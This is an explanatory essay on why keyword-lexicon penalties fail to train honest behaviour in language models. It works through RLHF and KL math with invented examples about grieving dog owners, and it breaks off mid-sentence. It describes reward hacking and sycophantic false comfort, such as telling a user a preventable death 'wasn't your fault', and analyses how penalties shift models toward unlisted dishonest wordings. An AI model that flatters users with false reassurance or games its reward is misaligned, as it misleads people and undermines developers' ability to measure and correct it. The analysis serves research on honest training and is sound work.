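# Why keyword lexicons fail as training signals for honest model behaviour

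## Word lists, training rewards and honest comfort

A keyword lexicon is a fixed list of words or phrases whose presence in a text counts as a sign of some quality, such as anger, confidence or flattery. Social scientists, who also call these lists dictionaries, have used them for decades to measure such qualities in speeches, essays and interviews. More recently, developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have used them in training. Chatbots tend to tell people what they want to hear, often in recognisable phrases such as "you're absolutely right" or "it wasn't your fault". A developer can list those phrases, search every reply for them during training, and lower the model's reward each time one appears. The developer hopes that a model that stops using the phrases will also stop flattering people and giving them false reassurance.

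### From words to a number

A lexicon program counts the words in a text that match entries on its list, then divides by the text's total word count so that a long speech does not outscore a short one merely for being long. *How It Works*, the guide to the best-known such program, LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), gives the example of a 1,000-word speech with 50 words from the positive-emotion list, which scores 5.0 per cent.

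The same calculation applies to a chatbot's reply. Suppose the list contains "you're absolutely right", "it wasn't your fault" and "you did everything you could", and the reply is: "I'm so sorry. It wasn't your fault, and you did everything you could for her." The reply has fifteen words and two matches, or 13.3 matches per hundred words.

Keyword counting predates the software that now does it. A timeline by the sociologist Chris Bail dates the first key-word count, by Harold Lasswell, to 1934, and analysts studied propaganda by hand during the Second World War. In 1961 Philip Stone and colleagues at Harvard moved the work to an IBM 7090 mainframe with a program they named the General Inquirer. According to Rockwell and Sinclair's *The Beginnings of Content Analysis*, the program took a text sentence by sentence, stripped common endings from the words, looked up each stem in a dictionary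 of categories, applied rules to separate the senses of common ambiguous words, and tallied the categories for each document. In an example from lecture slides for the Essex Summer School (2012), the category "self" contained "I", "me", "my", "mine" and "myself". In a 1968 review, James Merriman warned against inserting hypotheses into the data and "pulling them back out like rabbits from a hat". LIWC followed in the 1990s. The psychologist James Pennebaker had asked research assistants to analyse essays by reading them and found the results unreliable, so he and his student Martha Francis wrote a program that counted emotion words instead. The current version has more than 100 dictionaries, and according to LIWC's *Discover The World of Words*, more than 20,000 scientific articles use the software.

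Nguyen, Liakata and colleagues (2019), in *How we do things with words*, see transparency as a reason to sometimes prefer a dictionary to a machine-learning model, since anyone can read the list and work out why a text scored as it did. They add that the words' scores must match how people use those words in the texts being analysed. LIWC's makers concede that single matches can be wrong; for example, "mad" counts as anger even in "he's mad for her". They argue that these errors average out over a long text, because a happy writer will tend to use several happy words and few angry ones, and they advise some scepticism about any text of fewer than 25 to 50 words. The consoling reply above has fifteen words, and training acts on the score of each individual reply.

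### Training on a reward

A language model assigns a probability to every reply it could give to a prompt. Researchers call this distribution the model's policy and write it π(y|x), where x is the prompt and y is the reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard way to shape the policy, known as RLHF. Developers first teach the model to answer questions by having it imitate good answers. They then build a reward model, a second model that scores replies, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more likely.

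The reward model learns from comparisons in which people pick the better of two replies to the same prompt. Training adjusts the replies' scores until the gap between them predicts the choice. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. If the scores are equal, each reply has an even chance of being preferred. With a one-point lead, the model predicts that raters will prefer the higher-scoring reply about 73 per cent of the time, and with a two-point lead, about 88 per cent. The score therefore predicts human preference, and it reflects truth only to the extent that raters noticed it and cared about it.

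Training then runs in a loop. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a current version, Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each prompt, the policy produces a group of replies, the reward model scores them, and each reply's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average. The update makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If four replies to a grieving pet owner score 2.0, 1.6, 1.2 and 0.8, the average is 1.4, so the update favours the first two and discourages the others. Only the differences within the group matter, so adding ten points to all four scores would not change the update.

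A policy that chases the score for long enough can drift into replies that score well and serve people badly, which researchers call reward hacking. In a creative-writing run by Baldo and colleagues, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end, whatever the prompt. The usual brake is KL regularisation, a term that keeps the policy close to the model it started from. With that term, training maximises

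E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E[r(x,y)] is the average reward of the policy's replies and π₀ is the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the replies the policy gives. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they part. A larger β holds the policy closer to its start. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, explains why anyone would want that: a reward model is a reasonable guide near the replies it learned from, and without the brake a policy can collapse onto a narrow set of replies that exploit its errors.

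The best policy under this objective has a simple form, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. It multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(r(x,y)/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. If one reply scores a point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 7.4 when β is 0.5. So training reweights what the starting model would already have produced, and a reply that π₀ gave almost no probability needs a very high score to become common.

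### Subtracting for listed phrases

A phrase penalty leaves this machinery alone and changes the score. In place of r the developer uses

r'(x,y) = r(x,y) − λ·c(y)

where c(y) is the number of listed phrases in the reply and λ, a positive number that the developer picks, is the price of each one. Researchers call any such added term reward shaping. Suppose that, of the four replies above, the one that scored 2.0 contains two listed phrases and the others contain none. With λ at 0.5 its score falls to 1.0 and the group's average to 1.15, so the update now discourages the reply that the reward model liked best. The prompt x appears in r but not in c. Whatever the user said, the count comes out the same.

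Several recent training rewards work the same way but use a different detector. Baldo and colleagues also subtract 0.5 for each penalty a reply triggers, but a language model judges whether the reply shows the unwanted behaviour, and another model adds new penalties during training. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes a "Sycophancy Penalty" that applies when the similarity between the sentiment of a reply and that of the user's message exceeds a set threshold, and grows with the similarity.

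Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, use something closer to a word list. Their reward against sycophancy has five terms. One of them subtracts points when a lexical detector finds non-committal language, and further points the more strongly the reply implies the opinion the user has pressed on the model. When they removed that term, their measure of generic agreement rose from 0 to 0.287, while their other measures hardly changed. But the agreement measure uses the same hedge detector and the same test for the user's opinion as the penalty. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty suppresses what its own detectors pick up, but not that the model became more honest.

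Developers have reasons to want a training signal as simple as a count of listed words. They can switch it on quickly, which matters to a company in the position OpenAI was in in April 2025, when it had to withdraw a GPT-4o update that had made the model sycophantic. Baldo and colleagues trained for 200 steps per run with 512 replies per step, so their judge model had to evaluate roughly 100,000 replies each run, and they chose a small one to avoid slowing training. A string search over the same replies needs no second model and takes almost no time. Anyone can also check the list to see why a reply lost points.

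Counting words has helped at least one company find a fault. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a safety researcher noticed goblins and gremlins in ChatGPT's answers and asked for a count, which showed that use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company eventually traced the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality, removed that reward, and filtered training data that contained creature words. Somebody still had to read the matches, because raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same verbal tic, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

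### Honesty and comfort

A developer who wants a model to mention goblins less often can count every mention, whatever the context. Honesty is harder to count because it depends on how words relate to facts. An honest speaker does not assert what they have grounds to think false, or create a false impression by other means. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training its Claude models, sets a similar standard. It rules out plain falsehoods and false impressions created by technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implication. An honest reply can still be mistaken, because honesty depends on what the speaker has grounds to believe. A chatbot's grounds come from the conversation and general knowledge.

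Two hypothetical dog owners, Ruth and Colin, each notice that their dog is vomiting and off its food, but wait two days before going to the vet. Both dogs die. Each owner pastes the vet's report into a chatbot and asks whether the late visit caused the death. Ruth's dog had a cancer that had spread too far to treat before it showed any sign, so an earlier visit would not have helped. Colin's dog had a blocked intestine, and an operation on the first day would have saved it.

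"It wasn't your fault" is true for Ruth, so saying it to her is honest comfort, meaning consoling or reassuring words that are true and warranted in the case at hand. Saying it to Colin would be false comfort, because the facts of his case do not support it. He asked about the effect of the delay, and the sentence would leave him believing that the two days made no difference. That would be misleading even if someone excused him because he could not have known what the vomiting meant.

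"Warranted" matters in that definition as well as "true". If Ruth had pasted in no report, the same sentence would still be true, but only by luck. Palmer, Sandøe and Weary (2022), in *Ethicists’ commentary on fabricating the cause of death*, discuss a similar veterinary case. An apparently healthy twelve-year-old cat dies suddenly, and a post-mortem finds nothing significant. The pathologist, wanting to ease the owner's grief, reports a heart disease that can kill without warning and adds that nobody could have detected it sooner. Perhaps nobody could have detected whatever killed the cat, but the pathologist had no grounds for the diagnosis or for the reassurance she drew from it, so she gave the owner false comfort.

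A chatbot can still comfort Colin honestly. Anthropic discusses nearly the same situation, in which an owner whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Without claiming that nothing could have been done, the chatbot can console the owner by saying that things look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time and that their grief reflects how much they cared, both of which are also true of Colin.

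Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or sound judgement. In their mathematics, Shapira and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which a reply fails when it endorses a false belief the user has signalled, and they connect this failure to raters who favour agreement. Colin's case doesn't fit that definition. He correctly suspects that he waited too long, so a chatbot that reassures him is contradicting him. But he hopes to hear that reassurance, so it is sycophantic in the broader sense, and a detector built to look for agreement would miss it.

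A phrase list containing "it wasn't your fault" would flag the replies to both Colin and Ruth, because c(y) is 1 in both conversations. With λ at 0.5, each reply loses half a point, even though the sentence is false in one and true in the other.

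## What a phrase penalty does to the replies a model gives

Taking half a point off a reply's score makes a model give that reply less often. The formula for the best policy under KL-regularised training shows how much less often. For a prompt x, that policy is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula is older than chatbots: *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to work in control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007). Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short argument for why no other policy does better. For any policy π, the training objective equals

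β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and lowers the total otherwise, so maximising the objective moves the policy towards π*.

### The same factor for every flagged reply

A phrase penalty replaces r(x,y) with r(x,y) − λ·c(y). The exponential of a difference splits into a product, so the new best policy is

π′(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) · exp(−λ·c(y)/β)

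where ∝ means "equal once the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one". Apart from that rescaling, the first two factors are π*, the policy that training would have reached without the penalty. That leaves

π′(y|x) ∝ π*(y|x) · exp(−λ·c(y)/β)

The penalty takes the model's original odds of giving a reply, against one with no listed phrases, and multiplies them by exp(−λ/β) for each listed phrase the reply contains. With λ at 0.5, this factor is 0.61 when β is 1, 0.37 when β is 0.5, and 0.007 when β is 0.1.

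The factor does not depend on whether a reply is true, and any influence truth has through r is already part of π*. If the model would have given a certain honest reply twice as often as a certain dishonest one, and each contains one listed phrase, the penalty makes both rarer by the same proportion, so the model still gives the honest reply twice as often.

### Four kinds of reply to Colin

Colin delayed his dog's operation, and the dog died. An earlier operation would have saved it. He asks a model whether his delay caused the death. Suppose the list of penalised phrases contains "it wasn't your fault", "you did everything you could" and "you're absolutely right". Suppose also that, without the penalty, the model's replies to him would divide as follows (the proportions are invented).

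- 12 per cent are dishonest and flagged, such as "It wasn't your fault, and two days made no difference."
- 8 per cent are dishonest and unflagged, such as "Nothing you did could have changed this."
- 24 per cent are honest and flagged, such as "You're absolutely right that the delay mattered, but you couldn't have known that then."
- 56 per cent are honest and unflagged, such as "An earlier operation would have saved him, though that is much clearer now than it was on the first day."

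Suppose also that each flagged reply contains one listed phrase and that the factor exp(−λ/β) is 0.1, as it is when λ is 0.5 and β is about 0.22. The two flagged shares shrink from 12 and 24 to 1.2 and 2.4, while the unflagged shares stay at 8 and 56. The four shares now add up to 67.6, so dividing each by 0.676 makes them sum to 100 again.

| Replies to Colin | No penalty | Factor of 0.1 | Unlimited penalty |
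|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest, flagged | 12% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Dishonest, unflagged | 8% | 11.8% | 12.5% |
| Honest, flagged | 24% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Honest, unflagged | 56% | 82.8% | 87.5% |
| All flagged | 36% | 5.3% | 0% |
| All dishonest | 20% | 13.6% | 12.5% |

The penalty cuts the share of replies containing a listed phrase from 36 per cent to about 5 per cent, so a developer who tracks those phrases during training would think the problem had nearly gone. But dishonest replies fall only from 20 per cent to about 14 per cent, and false comfort that contains no listed phrase rises from 8 per cent to almost 12 per cent. Two-thirds of the replies that the penalty suppresses are honest.

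The penalty also makes the list worse at finding dishonest replies. Before training, the list flagged 12 of every 20 dishonest replies, a true positive rate of 60 per cent. Afterwards it flags 1.8 of every 13.6, or about 13 per cent. A developer who audits the trained model with the same list will find little dishonesty, mostly because the remaining dishonest replies are ones the list never covered. This happens even if the model learns no new wordings, and if it does learn some, the list will miss a larger share of the dishonest replies.

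### The floor under an unlimited penalty

A developer might respond by raising λ. As λ grows, the factor approaches zero and the flagged replies disappear, leaving 8 dishonest replies for every 56 honest ones. Raising λ therefore cannot push the dishonest share below 8/64, or 12.5 per cent, which is the share of dishonest replies among those without a listed phrase.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, work through the case of an unlimited penalty for a dialogue system that must never curse. Their target distribution gives replies with curse words zero probability and keeps the relative odds of the rest. They also point out that a developer can reach such a distribution without training, by discarding each unacceptable reply and drawing another. An unlimited phrase penalty therefore has the same effect on Colin's replies as redrawing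 until no listed phrase appears. This works well for cursing, where the developer only wants replies without curse words. It works poorly for honesty, because a reply such as "Nothing you did could have changed this" can be false without containing a listed phrase.

Most of the drop in dishonesty comes from the first increases in the penalty. Dymetman's formulas for rewards that take only two values apply here if every flagged reply has one match. To bring the flag rate on Colin's question down to 1 per cent, λ must be about 4.0 times β, compared with 2.3 times β for the factor of 0.1. Dishonest replies then make up 12.7 per cent of the total, less than one percentage point below their share when the flag rate was 5.3 per cent.

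The same penalty also has different effects on different prompts. If 90 per cent of the replies to another question contained one listed phrase, a factor of 0.1 would still leave 47 per cent of them flagged. A developer who judged the penalty by the share of replies flagged would be tempted to raise λ for such questions, which in practice often means raising it for every question.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish cases where the target distribution fails to capture what the developer wants from cases where training fails to reach the target. The 12.5 per cent floor is a flaw in the target, so more computing power, a better optimiser or a longer run would bring the model closer to a policy in which one reply in eight to Colin is dishonest.

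### When dishonesty falls and when it rises

The example depends on invented shares, but the condition behind it is general. Let t be the true positive rate, f the false positive rate, and k the factor exp(−λ/β). Among dishonest replies, a share t shrinks to k times its size and the rest keeps its weight, which leaves 1 − t(1 − k) of the original. Among honest replies, 1 − f(1 − k) is left. So

new odds of dishonesty = old odds × [1 − t(1 − k)] / [1 − f(1 − k)]

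For Colin, t is 0.6 and f is 24/80, or 0.3. The fraction is 0.46/0.73, or about 0.63. Multiplying the odds of 0.25 by this fraction gives odds of about 0.16, which correspond to the 13.6 per cent probability in the table.

The fraction is below one only when t is greater than f, so the dishonest share falls only if the list flags a larger proportion of dishonest replies than of honest ones. If the two rates are equal, the penalty can remove nearly every listed phrase without changing the dishonest share.

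If honest replies use the phrases more often than dishonest ones do, the penalty makes the model less honest. Suppose that 20 per cent of replies are again dishonest, with 6 per cent flagged and 14 per cent unflagged, and that the honest replies are 40 per cent flagged and 40 per cent unflagged. With a factor of 0.1, the flag rate drops from 46 per cent to about 8 per cent, while dishonesty rises from 20 per cent to about 25 per cent. On a chart of flagged phrases, this run would look about as successful as Colin's.

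A list with t above f can still be too weak to be useful. With an unlimited penalty, the fraction becomes (1 − t)/(1 − f). If the false positive rate stayed at 30 per cent, the list would have to catch at least 69 per cent of dishonest replies to Colin for any penalty to bring them below 10 per cent.

### The same sentence for Ruth and Colin

"It wasn't your fault" is true for Ruth, whose dog was beyond saving, but misleading for Colin. Suppose it is the only phrase on the list and would appear in 30 per cent of the replies to each of them without a penalty. A penalty factor of 0.1 cuts that to 4.1 per cent in both conversations.

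This is an improvement for Colin. Every reply with the sentence misleads him, so the false positive rate on his question is zero, and any true positive rate above zero satisfies the condition. On Ruth's question, if the replies that contain the sentence are otherwise accurate, every flag is a false alarm and the true positive rate is zero. Suppose that another 5 per cent of the replies to her wrongly suggest that an earlier visit might have saved the dog, and that none of these contains the listed phrase. The penalty then makes Ruth less likely to receive a true consolation, and the share of replies implying that she was to blame rises to 6.8 per cent.

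How much Ruth loses depends on the model's other replies. If many of them use unlisted words to say that an earlier visit would not have helped, she may still learn this. Colin may also still be told this in unlisted words, though in his case it is false.

Because the policy rescales the replies to each prompt separately, the condition on t and f has to hold for each prompt. A developer who pools the replies to thousands of users may find that the list flags a larger share of the dishonest replies than of the honest ones, and conclude that the penalty is safe. But the condition can still fail for individual prompts, as it does in Ruth's case.

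### Why the penalty changes which reply is best

In an older use of reward shaping, designers add a reward to help a learner find behaviour that the original reward already favours, and hope that the addition won't change which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when an added reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

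Rewards meant as hints can go badly wrong. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. A simpler example in the slides shows why. The learner loses one point for every step but gets a bonus of three for each step in the right direction. A step forward then earns two points and a step back loses one, so the learner gains a point from every round trip and can keep collecting points without reaching the goal.

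The remedy is to attach a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s that the learner can be in, and to add to each move from s to s′ the reward

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is how much a reward one step later is worth compared with a reward now. In the example, γ is 1 and the potential rises by three with each step towards the goal. A step forward earns two points as before, but a step back now costs four. The round trip loses two points, just as it did with no bonus at all.

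Ng and colleagues proved that adding a reward of this form never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, no other form has that guarantee unless the designer assumes something further about the problem. The first result follows from adding up F along a path. When γ is 1, the potentials in between cancel, leaving Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. The starting potential is the same for every policy. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that in tasks that end, the final potential must not depend on what the learner did. Designers usually set it to zero.

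Writing a reply fits this framework. *From r to Q* (2024) treats the prompt plus the text so far as the state, and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the move. The reward model's score arrives with the last token, and language-model training typically uses no discounting. By the theorem, two rewards that differ by Φ(s′) − Φ(s) have the same best policy, and this also holds for training with a KL term.

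A phrase penalty can be written as a potential, but that potential doesn't return to zero when the reply ends, as the condition requires. Let Φ(s) be −λ times the number of listed phrases written so far. Each time the model completes a listed phrase, the potential drops by λ, and the model loses λ in reward. When the reply ends, the potential is −λ·c(y), which depends on what the model wrote. To meet the condition, the last step would have to give back λ for every listed phrase. The penalty would then total zero, and the best policy would use the phrases as often as before.

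*Length Value Model* (2026) draws the same distinction for the length of a reply. Its shaping term changes the signals a model receives while writing, but does not directly reward it for finishing with a short text. A phrase penalty does reward the finished text for avoiding the listed phrases. Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to a reply telling Ruth it wasn't her fault, which contains a listed phrase, and 1.8 to a vaguer reply that doesn't. With λ at 0.5, the penalty lowers the first score to 1.5, so the vaguer reply scores higher.

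The formula for π* leads to the same conclusion more directly. A term that depends only on the prompt affects every reply equally, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalised. The phrase count varies between replies to the same prompt, so penalising it changes their relative probabilities.

A developer who adds the penalty because the reward model favours flattery may well want to change which reply is best. But then λ is part of the goal and needs its own justification. Setting it to 0.5 means judging that "it wasn't your fault" makes a reply half a point worse for every user who might read it, including Ruth.

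### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes the result when training fully optimises the policy, the model can represent any distribution, and exploration covers every relevant reply. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that common algorithms, including the group-based method described earlier, optimise only approximations of the objective.

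A model may also be unable to represent the optimal policy. Dymetman notes that researchers suspect even a check for one specific word can have an optimal policy that no standard language model can match, because matching it means adjusting the odds at every point where a reply could branch. Dymetman gives the example of a toy model that writes sequences of three symbols and earns a reward when the first matches the last. Nine of the 27 possible sequences pass, but the model's choice of last symbol depends only on the middle one, so it cannot reproduce the optimal policy. Training put 97 per cent of the probability on three sequences with 1/β at 5, and on one sequence with 1/β at 10. The optimal policy would have given about half its probability to six passing sequences that had almost none in the trained model.

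A chatbot is far more flexible than that, but a large phrase penalty similarly pushes it to avoid flags by giving less varied replies. The KL term offers limited protection. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that it penalises a policy for giving replies that were unlikely under the starting model, but not for dropping replies that the starting model would have given. A model can therefore settle on a few stock replies with little KL penalty, as long as they were reasonably common to begin with. If the stock reply to Colin is "Nothing you did could have changed this", dishonesty could end far above 12.5 per cent, whereas an honest stock reply could bring it almost to zero. The floor is exact for the ideal policy but only a rough guide for a real one.

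Some developers drop the KL term. Korbak and colleagues show that the best policy then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring reply, or on several if they tie. Colin's answer would be honest only if the reply with the highest value of r(x,y) − λ·c(y) happened to be honest. If raters preferred reassurance, that reply could easily be false comfort in words that aren't on the list.

Exploration matters because training can only adjust replies that the model produces. In group-based training, the penalty also works only when some replies in a group contain more listed phrases than others. If 90 per cent of the replies to a prompt contain one listed phrase, about 66 per cent of groups of four contain only such replies. All four lose the same λ, so the penalty has no effect on that update. Late in training, when only 5 per cent of replies are flagged, about 81 per cent of groups of four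 contain no flagged reply, so the remaining flagged replies decline slowly. A run that stops early can leave more flagged replies than the formula predicts.

The formula also treats each prompt as a separate problem, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so a reward applied to some prompts can change its answers to others. In one example, reported in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, OpenAI audited the reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality and found that in 76.2 per cent of datasets it tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI had applied that reward only when the personality was switched on, but the habit of mentioning these creatures spread to the model's other answers. OpenAI found that creature words became more common again in GPT-5.5, which never had the personality but had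 started training before the company traced the cause.

A phrase penalty discourages words rather than encouraging them, but like that reward, it changes weights that the model uses for every prompt. A developer could apply the penalty only to prompts in which users fish for praise, and the model might also stop telling grieving people that something wasn't their fault. It might no longer say so to Ruth, even if the training data contained no question like hers.

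## Where penalising or counting words works

A phrase penalty works well when using the listed word is itself the fault, as with cursing. A complete list of curse words has a true positive rate of 100 per cent and a false positive rate of zero, so the new odds of a bad reply are the old odds times the penalty factor k. The developer can bring these odds as close to zero as they like by raising λ. Unlike the odds for Colin, these have no floor, because the list catches every bad reply.

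Few published penalties are as clear-cut as that. Some recent ones target words that often accompany a fault but are sometimes useful, and their designers added safeguards that a penalty on "it wasn't your fault" would lack.

### Trimming "wait" and "hmm"

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often with many second thoughts such as "wait" and "hmm". Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty for these words, called ARLCP (Adaptive Reflection and Length Coordinated Penalty), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*. They had studied two small reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Wrong answers contained more of these words than right ones, and accuracy fell as the count rose.

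They built the list by using a language model to identify expressions of reflection in the two models' outputs, then analysing the results statistically. The list has thirteen entries, including "wait", "hold on", "double-check", "but" and "however". It overlaps heavily with the most frequent reflection words in three other models, although it omits "maybe", which was common in all three.

A list that includes "but" would be a poor test of needless reflection if it were used alone. ARLCP puts it inside a reward that depends first on whether the answer is right:

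r = C · (1 − α₁ · s(words) − α₂ · s(length))

C is 1 if the final answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. The function s scores a response's trigger-word count, or its length, from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the average for correct responses, and an average response scores 0.5. The weight α₁ is 0.05 for a response with up to 40 trigger words, 0.1 for one with 41 to 80, and 0.15 beyond that. The two weights always add up to 0.2.

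A correct answer with an average length and word count therefore scores 0.9. The most rambling correct answer scores at least 0.8, and a wrong answer scores 0 however concise it is. The trigger words only affect the ranking among correct answers. A phrase penalty on replies to Ruth and Colin has no equivalent of C, so it can rank a false reply above a true one.

Across five mathematics benchmarks, the smaller model's accuracy rose by an average of 5.8 percentage points while its responses became 53.1 per cent shorter. The larger model gained 2.7 points and its responses shrank by 35.0 per cent. On one problem, the original model used 9,713 tokens and 115 trigger words, and the trained one reached the same answer with 1,479 tokens and 8 trigger words.

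Yu and colleagues also tested the parts of the penalty separately on the smaller model. With only the word penalty, accuracy rose by 5.6 points and length fell by 29.6 per cent. With only a length penalty, the figures were 1.4 points and 58.1 per cent. This suggests that penalising the words is better for accuracy than penalising length. But all these gains are relative to the original model, and no run rewarded correct answers without a penalty, so part of the improvement may come from ordinary training on mathematics. The training algorithm mattered too. Accuracy fell by 2.7 points with Group Relative Policy Optimization, the group-based method described earlier.

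There is also evidence that the trigger words can be useful. In *T1*, Hou, Lv and colleagues (2025) found 234 steps at which a model's answer changed from wrong to right, and "wait" and "perhaps" were frequent in those steps. So "wait" can mark either wasted effort or a model catching its own mistake. ARLCP works despite this ambiguity because a model that drops a "wait" it needed will get the answer wrong and lose the whole reward.

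The software company JetBrains adapted ARLCP for its coding model, Mellum 2. The model's Thinking version reasons at length before answering, while its Instruct version is meant to answer briefly. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes an early training run in which the Instruct version began to think aloud in its answers, with remarks such as "Wait, let me check online or think again". JetBrains responded by counting words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm" in each correct response and multiplying its reward by a factor that shrank in three tiers as the count grew. They applied this only to tasks where the words did not belong in the output, so the Thinking version could still use them to reason about mathematics.

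Near the end of training, the average mathematics response contained 7.3 trigger words in a run without the penalty and 0.6 in the run with it. The count per 1,000 characters fell from 0.75 to 0.21, which implies that the average response shrank from roughly 9,700 characters to 2,900. The model therefore seems to have dropped much of the thinking aloud, not just the trigger words.

The effect on accuracy is less clear. After reinforcement learning, the Instruct version scored 41.7 per cent on AIME problems, up from 29.9 per cent, so the penalty did not prevent a large improvement. But Kojic and colleagues give no accuracy scores for a matching run without the penalty, so its own effect is unknown. The same training rid the model of a verbal habit but lowered its score on a test of spotting false premises in questions, from 24 to 18 per cent. No evidence links that drop to the word penalty,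 and the developers suspect that their training as a whole favours compliance.

A harsher penalty makes sense when the text is unusable regardless of its meaning. Hou and colleagues gave a flat reward of −1 to any response that was repetitive, too long, or garbled, for example by mixing languages. Their detectors looked for repeated word sequences, stray characters and improbable text. Because the −1 replaced the ordinary reward, a garbled response with the right answer scored below a readable one with the wrong answer. After 120 training steps, the share of responses to a set of mathematics problems that exceeded the length limit was 16.3 per cent without the penalty and 1.6 per cent with it, while accuracy was 76.4 per cent without it and 81.2 per cent with it. Simple detectors can find repetition and garbling without interpreting the text, but faults of meaning need a different detector,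 such as a language model that writes and applies the penalties.

### How word counts led OpenAI to a faulty reward

A word list can also be useful when it isn't part of the reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. By counting words, it found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. These increases did not seem especially alarming at the time, but a few months later, with GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a much larger one.

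OpenAI then broke the count down by the personality setting in ChatGPT, which users could choose. A playful personality called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response elsewhere. If the model had just picked up an internet fashion, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

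The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which explained part of the pattern. To explain the rest, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The comparison pointed to the Nerdy reward, which favoured creature words in 76.2 per cent of datasets. OpenAI also tracked mentions of the creatures during training with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion either way.

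OpenAI attributes the spread to a feedback loop. The reward favoured playful replies, and some of those mentioned goblins. When developers reused the model's replies as examples for later training, the model became even more likely to mention goblins. A search of the training examples used for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further checks found the other creature words, including "frog", though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

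OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after which mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4. Removing the reward and filtering the training data came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the instruction forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unless they are relevant to the user's query. A string search over replies could not apply that exception because it does not examine the query.

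Word counts revealed the habit, showed where it was concentrated, and helped identify the reward behind it. A penalty on "goblin" would have left that reward in place, and the model might have started mentioning raccoons instead. OpenAI's fix included filtering data with a word list, but it also removed the reward.

A developer worried about "you're absolutely right" could likewise count the phrase by model version and by setting, compare the rewards of replies with and without it on the same prompts, and read a sample of the matches. If the reward model scores replies higher for using the phrase even when the user is wrong, the developer has found a problem to fix. Meanwhile, the developer should keep the list out of the reward. In the example of Colin, a penalty cut the list's true positive rate from 60 to 13 per cent, which would make it a poor detector for later models.

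### Correcting a count with hand-labelled replies

An audit count gives the share of replies that contain a listed phrase. To estimate the share that are dishonest, a developer can have people label a random sample of replies and use the labels to correct the count. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for this correction that works with any automatic detector.

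Suppose a list flags 36 per cent of 10,000 replies to questions like Colin's. The developer draws another 400 replies at random from the same traffic, and trained readers check each one against the facts of the case. The results below are invented, like the earlier shares.

| Hand-labelled replies | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest | 44 | 30 | 74 |
| Honest | 92 | 234 | 326 |
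| Total | 136 | 264 | 400 |

In this random sample, the list flags 34 per cent of replies but only 18.5 per cent are dishonest, so its count is 15.5 percentage points too high. The list flags 36 per cent of the 10,000 replies, so the corrected estimate is 36 − 15.5, or 20.5 per cent. This estimate is unbiased however bad the list is, because the random sample provides a direct measure of the list's errors.

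A bad list does make the estimate less precise. The usual 95 per cent margin of error here is 5.3 points either way, compared with 3.8 points if the developer ignored the list and used the 400 labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by giving the automatic count a weight, w:

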